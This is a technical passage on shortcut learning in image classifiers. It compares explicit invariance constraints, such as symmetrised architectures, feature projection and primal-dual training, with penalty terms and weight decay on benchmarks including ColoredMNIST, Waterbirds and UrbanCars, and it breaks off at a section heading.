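# Explicit Invariance Constraints and Regularisation Penalties Against Shortcuts in Image Classifiers

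## Shortcuts, nuisance attributes and the meaning of invariance

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as waterbird or landbird. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its weights to minimise the average error on those pictures (the task loss). This procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It works well when later pictures resemble the training pictures, but when they don't, a classifier with 98% accuracy on familiar data can drop to about 20% on some kinds of image.

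Image classifiers often fail on new data because they rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the label in training, but whose link to the label changes afterwards. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cows photographed in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network can sort these pictures almost perfectly by telling green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a *nuisance attribute*, a property of the image that should not affect the predicted class, such as background, colour or scanner. A *stable feature*, such as the animal's shape, keeps its relation to the label when the data change.

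Engineers can respond to a shortcut by requiring the classifier to be invariant to the nuisance attribute within a stated tolerance. Alternatively, they can add a weighted penalty to the training objective for relying on the attribute, or leave the objective unchanged and modify the training data or the network's last layer. These remedies are difficult to compare, partly because "invariant" has several meanings and the literature uses "constraint" loosely.

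### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

If two classes are equally common and the background agrees with the label on 90% of training images but 10% of test images, a classifier that follows only the background scores 90% in training and 10% at test. Its accuracy on held-out images from the training source would not reveal the problem, since the background agrees with the label on 90% of those too.

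Whether ERM learns such a classifier depends on the other features in the images. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses this for two binary features. One is a stable feature that agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ everywhere. The other is a shortcut that agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies between *environments*. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, within which the link between nuisance and label is fixed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights adopts the shortcut rule whenever the average training value of $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$. Suppose the stable feature is right 75% of the time, so $\gamma = 0.5$. The background in the example has $\rho = 0.8$ in training, so the classifier adopts the shortcut. At test $\rho$ is $-0.8$, and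 the classifier's error is $(1-\rho)/2 = 0.9$, which is 65 percentage points higher than the error from using the stable feature alone.

Li's model also includes cases where the shortcut does no harm. If the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, training still gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to misclassify an image in any environment. If the background still agreed with the label on 80% of test images, the shortcut rule would be more accurate than the stable one. So a correlation in the training data does not prove that the classifier uses it, and a classifier that does use it will not necessarily fail.

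Deep networks are more prone to shortcuts than this linear model suggests. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In its synthetic data, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, yet nonlinear networks could still prefer the shortcut if its signal was strong enough. Greater depth increased this bias, while linear models showed little of it. In images containing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than birds do, so a network may rely on the background even when it is not the better predictor.

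### The test sets

A *shifted test set* consists of images in which the link between the nuisance attribute and the label is weaker than in training, absent, or reversed. Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a handful of such test sets.

ColoredMNIST is close to an image version of Li's model. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the handwritten digits 0–4 in MNIST one label and 5–9 the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the final label on 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. Because of the label noise, a classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%, which it reaches by recognising every digit correctly. Colour alone predicts the label with an average accuracy of 85% in training, so ERM favours classifiers that use it. The benchmark measures accuracy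 in the test environment, where the colour correlation is reversed. A result well above 75% there would be suspicious, since the classifier would have to be exploiting the reversed colours.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of each class appears on its usual background, according to *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024). In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so on data with the same mix, misclassifying every such image would barely lower a classifier's average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest test accuracy among the groups defined by each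 combination of label and nuisance attribute.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, use both the 95% version and a harder one, Waterbirds-100. In Waterbirds-100, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, while the test images still show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The training labels therefore don't show whether the task is to classify birds or scenery. Petryk and colleagues supply that information with phrases such as "a photo of a bird".

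Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with blond or dark hair as the label and gender as the nuisance attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, at 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Training and test images come from the same distribution, so the shift comes entirely from the scoring, which again uses worst-group accuracy. The images are real photographs, not composites, and pasting in another background does not change the nuisance attribute.

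UrbanCars has two nuisance attributes, the background and a second object beside the car. *ExMap* (2024) describes 4,000 images each of urban and country cars, with backgrounds and objects that are also either urban or country. The object matches the label with probability 0.95, independently of the background (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026), and the background matches it with the same probability. Both therefore differ from the label in about 0.25% of cases, or roughly ten training images per class. The 1,000 test images cover all eight combinations of car, background and object.

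Papers that use UrbanCars report accuracy gaps as well as worst-group accuracy. Each gap is the accuracy on images where the background, the object or both contradict the label, minus the accuracy on data like the training set. For ERM, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports gaps of −8.3 points for the background, −10.1 for the object and −61.4 for both. When only one cue contradicts the label, the other still supports the correct prediction, so a test that varied a single nuisance attribute would badly understate the problem.

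The table gives ERM's results. The ColoredMNIST figures come from Arjovsky and colleagues, the Waterbirds and CelebA figures from Sagawa and colleagues, and the UrbanCars figures from *Peel, Don't Whack*. For ColoredMNIST, the first column of figures is accuracy in the training environments.

| Test set | Familiar data (%) | After the shift (%) | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 87.4 | 17.1 | accuracy with colour reversed |
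| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | worst of four groups |
| CelebA hair colour | 94.8 | 41.1 | worst of four groups |
| UrbanCars | 98.5 | 20.0 | worst of eight groups |

Such figures do not transfer well between papers. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) ran ERM on UrbanCars using fixed features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. Worst-group accuracy was 20.4%, almost the same as in the table. But when only the background contradicted the label, accuracy was 45.4%, whereas the gap in *Peel, Don't Whack* implies about 90%.

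### Three meanings of invariance

Write $f$ for the classifier, $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its label and $V$ for the nuisance attribute. The most literal kind of invariance is counterfactual:

$$f(X(v)) = f(X(v')) \quad \text{for all } v, v'.$$

This means that the output stays the same when only the nuisance attribute changes. Here $X(v)$ is the image as it would have looked had the nuisance attribute taken the value $v$. Usually only one version of an image exists. When both exist, they form an *invariant pair*, two images with the same task-relevant content but different values of the nuisance attribute. Bai and colleagues made 256 pairs for ColoredMNIST, each showing one digit in both colours, and 240 for Waterbirds, each showing one bird on land and on water. They call the extended datasets ColoredMNIST-INV and Waterbirds-INV. Without pairs, one can use consequences of the definition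 that are observable in ordinary data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) does this, but says that training a model to satisfy these consequences achieves only partial invariance. It also warns that a method suited to one causal structure may do poorly under another.

A statistical kind of invariance asks for independence, either overall or within each label:

$$f(X) \perp V \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(X) \perp V \mid Y.$$

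Under this condition, the output carries no information about the nuisance, either among all images or among images with the same label. Enforcing it requires nuisance labels but not paired images. It is also a weaker constraint on any single image, because changing the background could flip as many birds from "water" to "land" as from "land" to "water" without changing the overall distribution of outputs.

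The overall and within-label versions conflict when label and nuisance correlate. In the 90% example even a flawless classifier violates overall independence, because its output equals the label and the label predicts the background; enforcing the condition on such data costs accuracy. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, get round this by reweighting. They give each image the weight

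$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(V=v)}{P(Y=y,\,V=v)},$$

which in the example is about 0.56 for images whose background agrees with the label and 5 for the others. In the reweighted data label and background are unrelated, and Makar and colleagues ask for independence there, between the nuisance and the network's internal representation of the image. The method needs at least some images of every combination. Waterbirds-100 has none for two of its four groups, so there is nothing to weight up.

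Arjovsky and colleagues propose a definition that needs neither pairs nor nuisance labels, only a record of which environment each image came from. Split the classifier into a representation $\Phi$ and a final layer $w$, and let $R^e$ be the expected loss in environment $e$. The requirement is

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The definition requires the same final layer to be the best one in every environment. On ColoredMNIST, a representation that keeps only colour fails this test because the best final layer relies more on colour when it agrees with the label 90% of the time than when it agrees 80% of the time. If the agreement were 90% in both training environments, colour would pass, so the definition rules out a shortcut only when the shortcut's relationship to the label differs between environments.

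A classifier can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that matching the distribution of outputs within each label would in principle solve ColoredMNIST as well as their own criterion does. It would fail if the mix of digits differed between environments, because the outputs for a given label would then differ for a legitimate reason. A classifier that gives every image the same output satisfies both counterfactual invariance and independence but is useless, so invariance is always imposed alongside the task loss.

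### Constraints, penalties and generic regularisation

Let $L(\theta)$ be the task loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and $g(\theta)$ a measure of how far it violates the chosen invariance, for instance the average difference in output between members of an invariant pair. There are two standard ways to combine them:

$$\text{constrained:}\quad \min_\theta L(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ g(\theta)\le\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{penalised:}\quad \min_\theta L(\theta)+c\,g(\theta).$$

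The *constraint level* $\epsilon$ is the largest violation allowed. The *penalty coefficient* $c$ is a fixed weight on the violation relative to the task loss. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position* that the level has the same units as the violation, whereas the coefficient has no meaning by itself. If the level is 0.02, for example, anyone can check whether the finished classifier's outputs differ by at most 0.02 on average. A coefficient of 10 sets no such limit, because the resulting violation also depends on the scale of both terms and on the data.

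An *explicit constraint* requires the classifier to meet a stated level of invariance. Engineers can build that invariance into the classifier or train towards it with a method such as *primal-dual training*, which adjusts the weight on the constraint according to the current violation. An *invariance penalty* is a fixed-weight term that discourages dependence on a named nuisance attribute or on the environment. *Generic regularisation* limits the network without naming any nuisance attribute. The usual example is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

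*GRIT* has a compact case of the first two, for a linear classifier with weights $w$ on fixed features. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference in features between the members of pair $j$, out of $k$ pairs. A *consistency penalty* adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w^\top\delta_j)^2$$

to the loss, which discourages a response to every direction in which the pairs differ, and most strongly where they differ most. The explicit constraint is $Pw=0$, where $P$ picks out a few leading directions of difference. Bai and colleagues enforce it by *projection*: they remove those directions from the features before fitting, so the classifier cannot respond to them at all.

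Generic regularisation has no such target, and that can backfire. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay coefficient on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1.0, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while its average accuracy stayed above 95%. When they trained on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. Weight decay limits how much a network can fit, and the rest of the objective determines which examples it fits poorly, which under ERM were the rare birds.

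A paper's terminology is a poor guide to which of these it uses. Belharbi, Hérault and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks Regularization Through Class-wise Invariant Representation Learning*, classify methods that add a penalty term as "analytical constraints" and describe their own weighted term as constraining the hidden layers. Petryk and colleagues describe constraining the classification evidence, but they do so with an attention term multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Makar and colleagues analyse a bound on the violation in their theory but minimise a weighted sum in training. Arjovsky and colleagues start from a constrained problem, find it too hard to solve, and explicitly replace it with a penalty. The objective that the training code minimises is a better guide. If the coefficient stays fixed and the objective includes no constraint level, the method is a penalty.

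The claim that explicit invariance beats regularisation can mean two things. The first is that targeting a known nuisance attribute works better than generic regularisation. Makar and colleagues offer evidence for this by comparing their penalty with standard regularisation, although their method also uses nuisance labels that weight decay does not. The second is that a constraint works better than a penalty aimed at the same nuisance attribute. Even a large improvement over weight decay is not evidence for this, because both methods in that comparison are penalties. A proper test would give the constraint and the penalty the same pairs or nuisance labels, use the same measure of violation, and search fairly over the penalty's coefficients. The projection and the consistency penalty in *GRIT* can use the same pairs and features, but they also differ in which directions they act on, so a gap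 in accuracy between them would not by itself show that constraints work better than penalties.

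## The case for explicit constraints, and how they are enforced

Advocates of constraints argue mainly from accountability. Ramirez and colleagues have in mind requirements set outside the training run, such as a fairness limit or a memory budget. With a constraint, the requirement enters the training problem as a number, such as 0.02. The finished classifier either meets that level or fails to, so an auditor can check any claim that it does, and a customer can dispute it. An engineer who wants to relax the requirement has to raise the number, and colleagues can see that the problem has changed.

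A penalty does not specify how large a violation is allowed. Lowering its coefficient from 10 to 5 relaxes the requirement, but it looks like ordinary hyperparameter tuning. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classifier whose fairness gap should be zero. Its engineers accept a small gap in return for accuracy, then evaluate the classifier on accuracy alone and never state the gap they accepted. They could measure the gap at any time, but without a stated limit they could not judge whether a gap of 0.03 was acceptable.

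Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties because training with a fixed coefficient may be unable to reach the constrained solution, and because finding a usable coefficient can take many training runs. The accountability argument does not depend on either objection, and would hold even if the first coefficient tried happened to produce exactly the right classifier.

They limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements. For a soft preference, or a proxy with no obvious threshold, they think a penalty may be more suitable. They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations of the stated level and so keep that level in the formula. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that a fixed penalty is often good enough, and that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, though they point out that penalties share this last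 weakness.

The argument for constraints applies only to non-negotiable requirements, and the position paper's examples come from fairness, model size, language-model safety and physics. Invariance to a shortcut may not be such a requirement. Someone who trains a bird classifier usually wants accuracy on waterbirds over land, and invariance to the background is a means to that. Nobody has demanded that outputs differ by at most 0.02 when the background changes, and no natural threshold exists. By that criterion, a penalty may be the better choice. The argument for constraints is stronger when invariance is itself the requirement, such as when a hospital must show that a diagnosis does not depend on the scanner.

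Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly wherever the problem's structure allows it, for example through a specialised architecture or a projection. For other problems at the scale of deep learning, they recommend weights that adapt during training.

### Building the symmetry into the classifier

The strongest guarantee comes from a classifier that cannot violate the invariance whatever its weights are. One recipe works for any classifier $f$. Choose a set $G$ of transformations, such as the eight rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself, run $f$ on every transformed copy of the image, and average the outputs:

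$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T\in G} f(Tx).$$

Rotating the image by 90° first only reorders the same eight terms, so the average stays the same. This argument requires $G$ to be a group, meaning that each transformation has an inverse in the set and that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying one in the set. When $G$ is a group, the invariance is exact on every image, including images unlike anything in the training set. Designers can also build the symmetry into the layers, which avoids running the classifier eight times.

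D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, tested both designs on shortcuts. Their classifiers were very small simulated quantum circuits that encoded a 16×16 image in eight qubits, had 24 trainable parameters and learned from at most 40 images. The four tasks were to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s, crosses from squares, two types of galaxy, and two types of blood cell. The images appeared in random orientations. The experimenters added a small patch to each training image, in one corner for one class and in the corner a quarter turn away for the other.

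The circuits without the symmetry learned the patch. Their accuracy was almost perfect on test images that carried the patch of their class, but fell to chance when a random rotation or reflection moved it. On the three tasks with real images, it was also close to chance when there was no patch. Moving the patch made no difference to the symmetric circuits. A quarter turn maps one class's patch onto the other's, and the objects already appear in every orientation, so these circuits could not use the patch's position and had to learn the digits, galaxies and cells instead.

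However, removing the patch from the galaxy images lowered the symmetric circuits' accuracy too. The patch accounted for a fifth of each encoded image's squared norm, so removing it shifted the outputs for both classes and pushed many images across the decision threshold. Moving the threshold restored the accuracy.

A symmetric classifier can also use a symmetric cue. As a control, D'Ambruoso and colleagues marked one class with a bright patch in the centre and the other with patches in all four corners. No rotation or reflection turns one pattern into the other, so the symmetry does not prevent the classifier from using them to tell the classes apart. A watermark in the middle of every picture of one class would be such a cue.

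The method therefore suits nuisances that engineers can write as a transformation and apply to any image, such as colour in ColoredMNIST. Swapping the red and green channels twice restores the original digit, so averaging over an image and its swapped copy would remove the colour shortcut exactly. But no comparable pixel operation moves the bird in an arbitrary photograph from water to land.

The guarantee also depends on two design decisions. First, the symmetry must leave the label unchanged. When the digits were upright in both training and test, the circuit without the symmetry was more accurate than the one with it, because a fixed orientation helps to identify a digit. Second, the whole classifier must be symmetric. One of the four designs combined a symmetric circuit with an asymmetric final measurement, and it overfitted as badly as a circuit without the symmetry.

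### Removing directions from the features

For backgrounds, engineers can often make examples of the change even though they have no formula for it. GRIT, the projection method of Bai and colleagues, learns the constraint from such invariant pairs. It starts from a pretrained network $\phi$ whose weights stay fixed and which turns each image into a list of $d$ numbers, its features. The procedure has five steps:

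1. For each of $k$ pairs, subtract the features of one member from those of the other: $\delta_j = \phi(x_j)-\phi(x_j')$.
2. Form the pair covariance, a matrix that records how strongly the pairs differ in each direction:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^\top.$$
3. Find its $r$ leading eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_r$, the perpendicular directions in which the pairs differ most, and set $P=\sum_a u_a u_a^\top$.
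4. Replace the features $z$ of every image with $(I-P)z$, which has no component in those directions.
5. Fit the classifier on the result, using validation data to choose $r$.

A made-up example with two features shows the effect. Let the first feature measure water and the second the shape of the beak, and let three pairs differ by (3, 0.1), (2, −0.2) and (4, 0.1). The covariance is then

$$\Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 9.67 & 0.10\\ 0.10 & 0.02\end{pmatrix},$$

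and its leading direction is about (1, 0.01). Removing it leaves almost pure beak shape. A linear classifier fitted afterwards still has a weight on water, because the estimated direction is slightly off, but that weight is only about 1% of its weight on the beak.

Any classifier fitted on the projected features, including a nonlinear one, is exactly invariant to the removed directions. Adding any amount of $u_1$ to an image's features leaves the output unchanged, even for new images. Once the directions are chosen, the size of the differences doesn't matter. For example, if the covariance is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, removing one direction forces the weight on the first feature to zero, and the same happens if the 4 becomes a 9. A consistency penalty with a fixed coefficient would penalise that weight more than twice as heavily in the second case.

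The classifier is still not exactly invariant to the background, because two pictures of one bird can differ in the directions that remain and so receive different labels. To bound the harm, Bai and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the features contain a linear subspace of stable information, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The nuisance directions are those perpendicular to this subspace. The second assumption is that each pair difference is a nuisance change plus independent random noise of equal strength in all directions, and that the nuisance changes together cover every nuisance direction.

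Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and $s$ the strength of the weakest nuisance direction among the pairs. Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the classifier's loss after the shift. With the right $r$, and leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the part of the bound that comes from estimating the directions is

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{s}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{s}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

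Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound on the error in the estimated nuisance directions. But the bound depends on the direction that varies least among the pairs, so a thousand pairs that all vary the background in the same way do little good if another nuisance direction barely appears. In a test on digits with two artificial colour cues, where the experimenters knew the true nuisance directions, the error fell at close to the predicted rate.

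The simple formula applies only when there are more pairs than features. The experiments on ColoredMNIST-INV and Waterbirds-INV used 512 features and at most 256 pairs, so only a longer, looser version of the bound covers them. The proof also assumes that the classifier minimises the loss over the whole training distribution rather than a finite sample of labelled images. The bound explains which properties of the pairs matter, but is less useful for predicting the accuracy of a particular classifier.

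If $r$ is too small, the projection leaves some nuisance variation in place, and Bai and colleagues show that for any fitted classifier that uses that variation, there are shifts that make the classifier wrong on almost every image. If $r$ is too large, the projection may delete stable information. Poor pairs can cause the same loss even when $r$ is right. For example, if the editing software blurs the bird's outline whenever it replaces the background, the outline may vary more between pair members than some aspect of the background does, and the projection would then remove the outline first. Pairs can also leave nuisance variation in place. In UrbanCars, pairs that change only the background carry little information about the second object, so the projection may not remove the variation in that object.

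### Adjusting the weight during training

Projection works on features that stay fixed. When engineers train the whole network, the features change at every step, and they usually have no structure that would enforce the constraint directly. Primal-dual training treats the weight on the constraint as something to adjust along with the network. Let $L(\theta)$ again be the task loss, $g(\theta)$ the measured violation and $\epsilon$ the constraint level. The weight, called a multiplier and written $\lambda$, usually starts at zero. Training alternates between two updates:

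$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(g(\theta)-\epsilon)\}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta)+\lambda\, g(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose the level is 0.025, the measured violation is 0.225 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier then rises by 0.1, and the next update of the network puts more weight on invariance. If the violation later drops to 0.005, the multiplier falls by 0.01 and training shifts back toward the task. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting $\eta$ to zero turns the method back into a fixed penalty. In their two timing tests, the extra update slowed training by about 5% and 2%. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no available classifier can meet the level.

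Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, applied this to invariance across environments such as hospitals. Let $G(X,e)$ be the image $X$ as it would look in environment $e$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(X),\,f(G(X,e))\big)\big]\le\epsilon \quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

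Real datasets rarely contain the same slide or street in two environments, so the method first trains a second network to translate images from one environment to another. The classifier's training loop then takes a batch of images, translates each one, and measures the average distance between its predictions for the original and translated images. It updates the classifier on the task loss plus $\lambda$ times that distance, then updates $\lambda$. On ColoredMNIST, the translator produces invariant pairs by, for example, turning a red 5 into a green 5.

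The constraint limits an average distance, so some individual images can violate it badly. Robey and colleagues set the level to 0.025 on ColoredMNIST and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. In a two-class problem, going from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other gives a divergence of about 2.65. A classifier could therefore reverse its prediction in this way on almost one image in a hundred and still satisfy the constraint, provided it left its other predictions unchanged. The measured distance will also be small if the translator barely alters the background, even for a classifier that relies heavily on backgrounds.

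Robey and colleagues prove that the optimal value of their training problem is close to the lowest loss that any exactly invariant classifier could achieve. One part of the gap is proportional to $\epsilon$, another depends on how well the network can approximate arbitrary classifiers, and a third shrinks like $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ with the number $N$ of training images. A second theorem extends the result to the alternating updates if each update of the network nearly minimises the current weighted loss. In the working algorithm, each update is instead a single gradient step, and all environments share one multiplier, although the theory gives each its own. Neither theorem proves that the finished classifier meets the level, since both concern only the value of the objective. The direct evidence that classifiers meet it comes from tracking the average distance during training on ColoredMNIST.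 Two of three classifiers met the level early, and the third did so only after the multiplier had risen. A version with a fixed weight failed to meet it.

The theory also assumes that the environment changes how an image looks but not the relation between image and label, which many shortcuts violate. In its causal model, the label does not influence the nuisance attribute, but the designers of ColoredMNIST chose each digit's colour according to its label. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset falls outside their theory, although their method did well on it. The theory better fits stain colours that vary between hospitals regardless of diagnosis.

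Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, use the same kind of update but constrain a different quantity. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated or shifted ones. Usually the altered copies simply join the training set. In this method, the task loss on the original images remains the objective, and the loss on the altered copies becomes the constraint:

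$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(TX),\,Y\big)\big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $T$ a transformation chosen to be difficult for the current classifier. To find a difficult one, the algorithm draws a transformation at random and then proposes another. If the second gives a higher loss, it replaces the first. Otherwise it replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two losses. The experiments made only two such proposals per image.

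In this setting, training with a multiplier of $\lambda$ on the constraint is equivalent to showing the network an altered copy with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and the original otherwise. At $\lambda=1$ half the images are altered, and at $\lambda=0$ augmentation stops. The method therefore adjusts the amount of augmentation during training, whereas a penalty fixes it in advance.

Limiting the loss on altered copies only loosely limits how much the output changes. A classifier with a constant output is perfectly invariant, but it has a high loss on altered copies and can violate the constraint. A classifier can also satisfy the constraint when $\epsilon$ is large while giving an image and its rotated copy noticeably different probabilities. How strict the constraint is depends on $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the multiplier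 dropped almost to zero once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively, so the constraint had little influence by the end of training.

Hounie and colleagues' theory bounds the gap between the optimal values of two problems, but they warn that this does not guarantee that the trained network is nearly optimal or even approximately satisfies the constraints. A stronger guarantee holds for a classifier that picks at random among versions of the network saved during training, but this requires storing the weights at every iteration. Their test images come from the same source as the training data, so their results do not directly measure reliance on shortcuts.

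Their experiments also weaken the accountability argument. A constraint makes engineers accountable only if someone sets its level for reasons other than accuracy, but Hounie and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best cross-validation accuracy. A reader can still see the level and check whether the classifier meets it, but the level is a tuned hyperparameter, and relaxing it to improve accuracy is part of the procedure. GRIT's $r$ is similar, since the validation score determines how many directions the classifier must ignore.

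### Holding back the task while pairs disagree

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, train the whole network on invariant pairs with neither a fixed penalty nor a multiplier. Their method, IPG, makes two updates for each batch of training images:

1. Draw a batch of invariant pairs. Record the disagreement rate $q$, which is the share of pairs whose two members receive different predicted classes.
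2. Take a corrective step. Multiplying each feature by its final-layer weights gives its contribution to each class score, and the step makes these contributions more alike within pairs. A second term keeps images of different classes at least a set distance apart, because otherwise the network could comply by treating all images alike.
3. Take a task step on the labelled images, with a gradient whose length depends on $q$. If $q$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, rescale the gradient to a fraction $\alpha$ of the corrective gradient's length. If $q$ is below $\tau$, leave it as it is, up to a maximum of twice that length.

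The best settings on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100 were $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. With these settings and 50 pairs in a batch, five disagreements are enough to make the task gradient a tenth as long as the corrective gradient. With four, it may be up to twenty times that length. When the two kinds of batch are the same size, training takes about three times as much compute as ERM.

IPG lies between a constraint and a penalty. Like a constraint, it has a stated level that anyone can check, which is that fewer than 10% of pairs should disagree, and the balance between task and correction changes when the rate crosses that threshold. But the corrective step continues after the network meets the level, as a penalty would. IPG also applies the same $\alpha$ after a thousand violations as after one, whereas a multiplier keeps rising for as long as a violation lasts. The correction acts on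 feature contributions, while the threshold is based on predicted classes. The level is again a tuned setting, and on CelebA a threshold of about 0.5 worked better, which allows disagreement on nearly half the pairs.

Surner and colleagues prove that while $q$ is at or above the threshold, each pair of steps reduces the corrective loss. The idea is simple. Let $v$ be the corrective gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. For small $\eta$, the corrective step lowers the corrective loss by about $\eta\lVert v\rVert^2$. The task step is only $\alpha$ times as long, so even if it points in exactly the opposite direction it can undo no more than $\alpha\eta\lVert v\rVert^2$. The net reduction is at least

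$$\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha<1$. With $\alpha=0.1$, at least nine tenths of the correction survives.

From this, Surner and colleagues conclude that the disagreement rate falls below $\tau$ after a finite number of steps. The conclusion requires the corrective loss to be smooth and convex, so that it has no misleading local minima, and requires some setting of the weights to satisfy both parts of the correction perfectly. They accept that in practice the result applies mainly near a local minimum, because the loss of a deep network is not convex. Even there, it covers only the pairs used in training and does not guarantee that the rate stays below $\tau$. Once the rate is below $\tau$, the task gradient can be twice as long as the corrective one and may push the network back towards the shortcut. They leave the question of when this happens to future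 work.

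## The case for penalties, and how they work

Anyone who imposes a constraint must first choose its level, but for most shortcuts nobody knows the right one, and even zero can be wrong. When background and label agree on 90% of images, a flawless classifier labels 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land as waterbirds. The gap between those rates is 0.8, so a limit of 0.02 would rule that classifier out. Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers: when label and nuisance attribute correlate in the data, the smallest level that still admits the best shortcut-free classifier is above zero. Their theorem gives that level only up to an unknown constant. A penalty on the same gap would also move the classifier away from the best one, but only slightly if the coefficient were small.

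The measured violation is also usually a noisy proxy for how much the classifier relies on the nuisance. Edited image pairs differ in more than the background, and estimates vary from batch to batch. Enforcing the constraint exactly can therefore force the classifier to discard a useful feature that the measure wrongly counts as nuisance. A penalty is traded off against the task loss, so the classifier can keep such a feature if it greatly improves predictions.

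Penalties are also easy to add to existing training code. They work with any network that learns by gradient descent, without a special architecture, frozen features or a second update rule. The measure must be differentiable and fast enough to compute at every step. *DISCO* (2025) uses conditional distance correlation, which measures the dependence between two variables at a fixed value of a third. Earlier ways of calculating it required too much computation for deep learning, so the paper introduces two estimators that work with backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients.

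The choice of penalty depends largely on what the engineer knows about the nuisance. Invariant pairs give the most direct information, but many datasets have only nuisance labels, a record of environments, or nothing at all.

### Penalising disagreement within pairs

Given $k$ invariant pairs $(x_j, x_j')$, the consistency penalty for a general classifier is

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert f_\theta(x_j)-f_\theta(x_j')\rVert^2,$$

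where $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class scores for image $x$. If the waterbird score is 2.0 for a bird on water and 0.5 for the same bird on land, that score adds 2.25 to the sum. A gap of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, so the penalty mostly corrects large disagreements. It draws the two scores together without indicating which was right, and the task loss has to settle that.

A simplified calculation shows how the penalty and the task loss share control of one feature. Let $w_0$ be the weight that ERM would give the feature, $a$ the curvature of the task loss (how steeply it rises as the weight moves away from $w_0$), and $s$ the average squared difference in the feature between pair members. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives

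$$\min_w\ \frac{a}{2}(w-w_0)^2+\lambda s w^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=\frac{a}{a+2\lambda s}\,w_0.$$

With $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, a water feature that differs strongly within pairs ($s=9$) keeps about 5% of its weight, while a beak feature that the editing software accidentally blurred ($s=0.1$) keeps 83%. If the beak matters more to the task, so that $a=5$, it keeps 96%. No finite $\lambda$ brings the water weight to exactly zero. That is a defect if exact invariance is required, but it also limits the damage from bad pairs.

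### Matching distributions with nuisance labels

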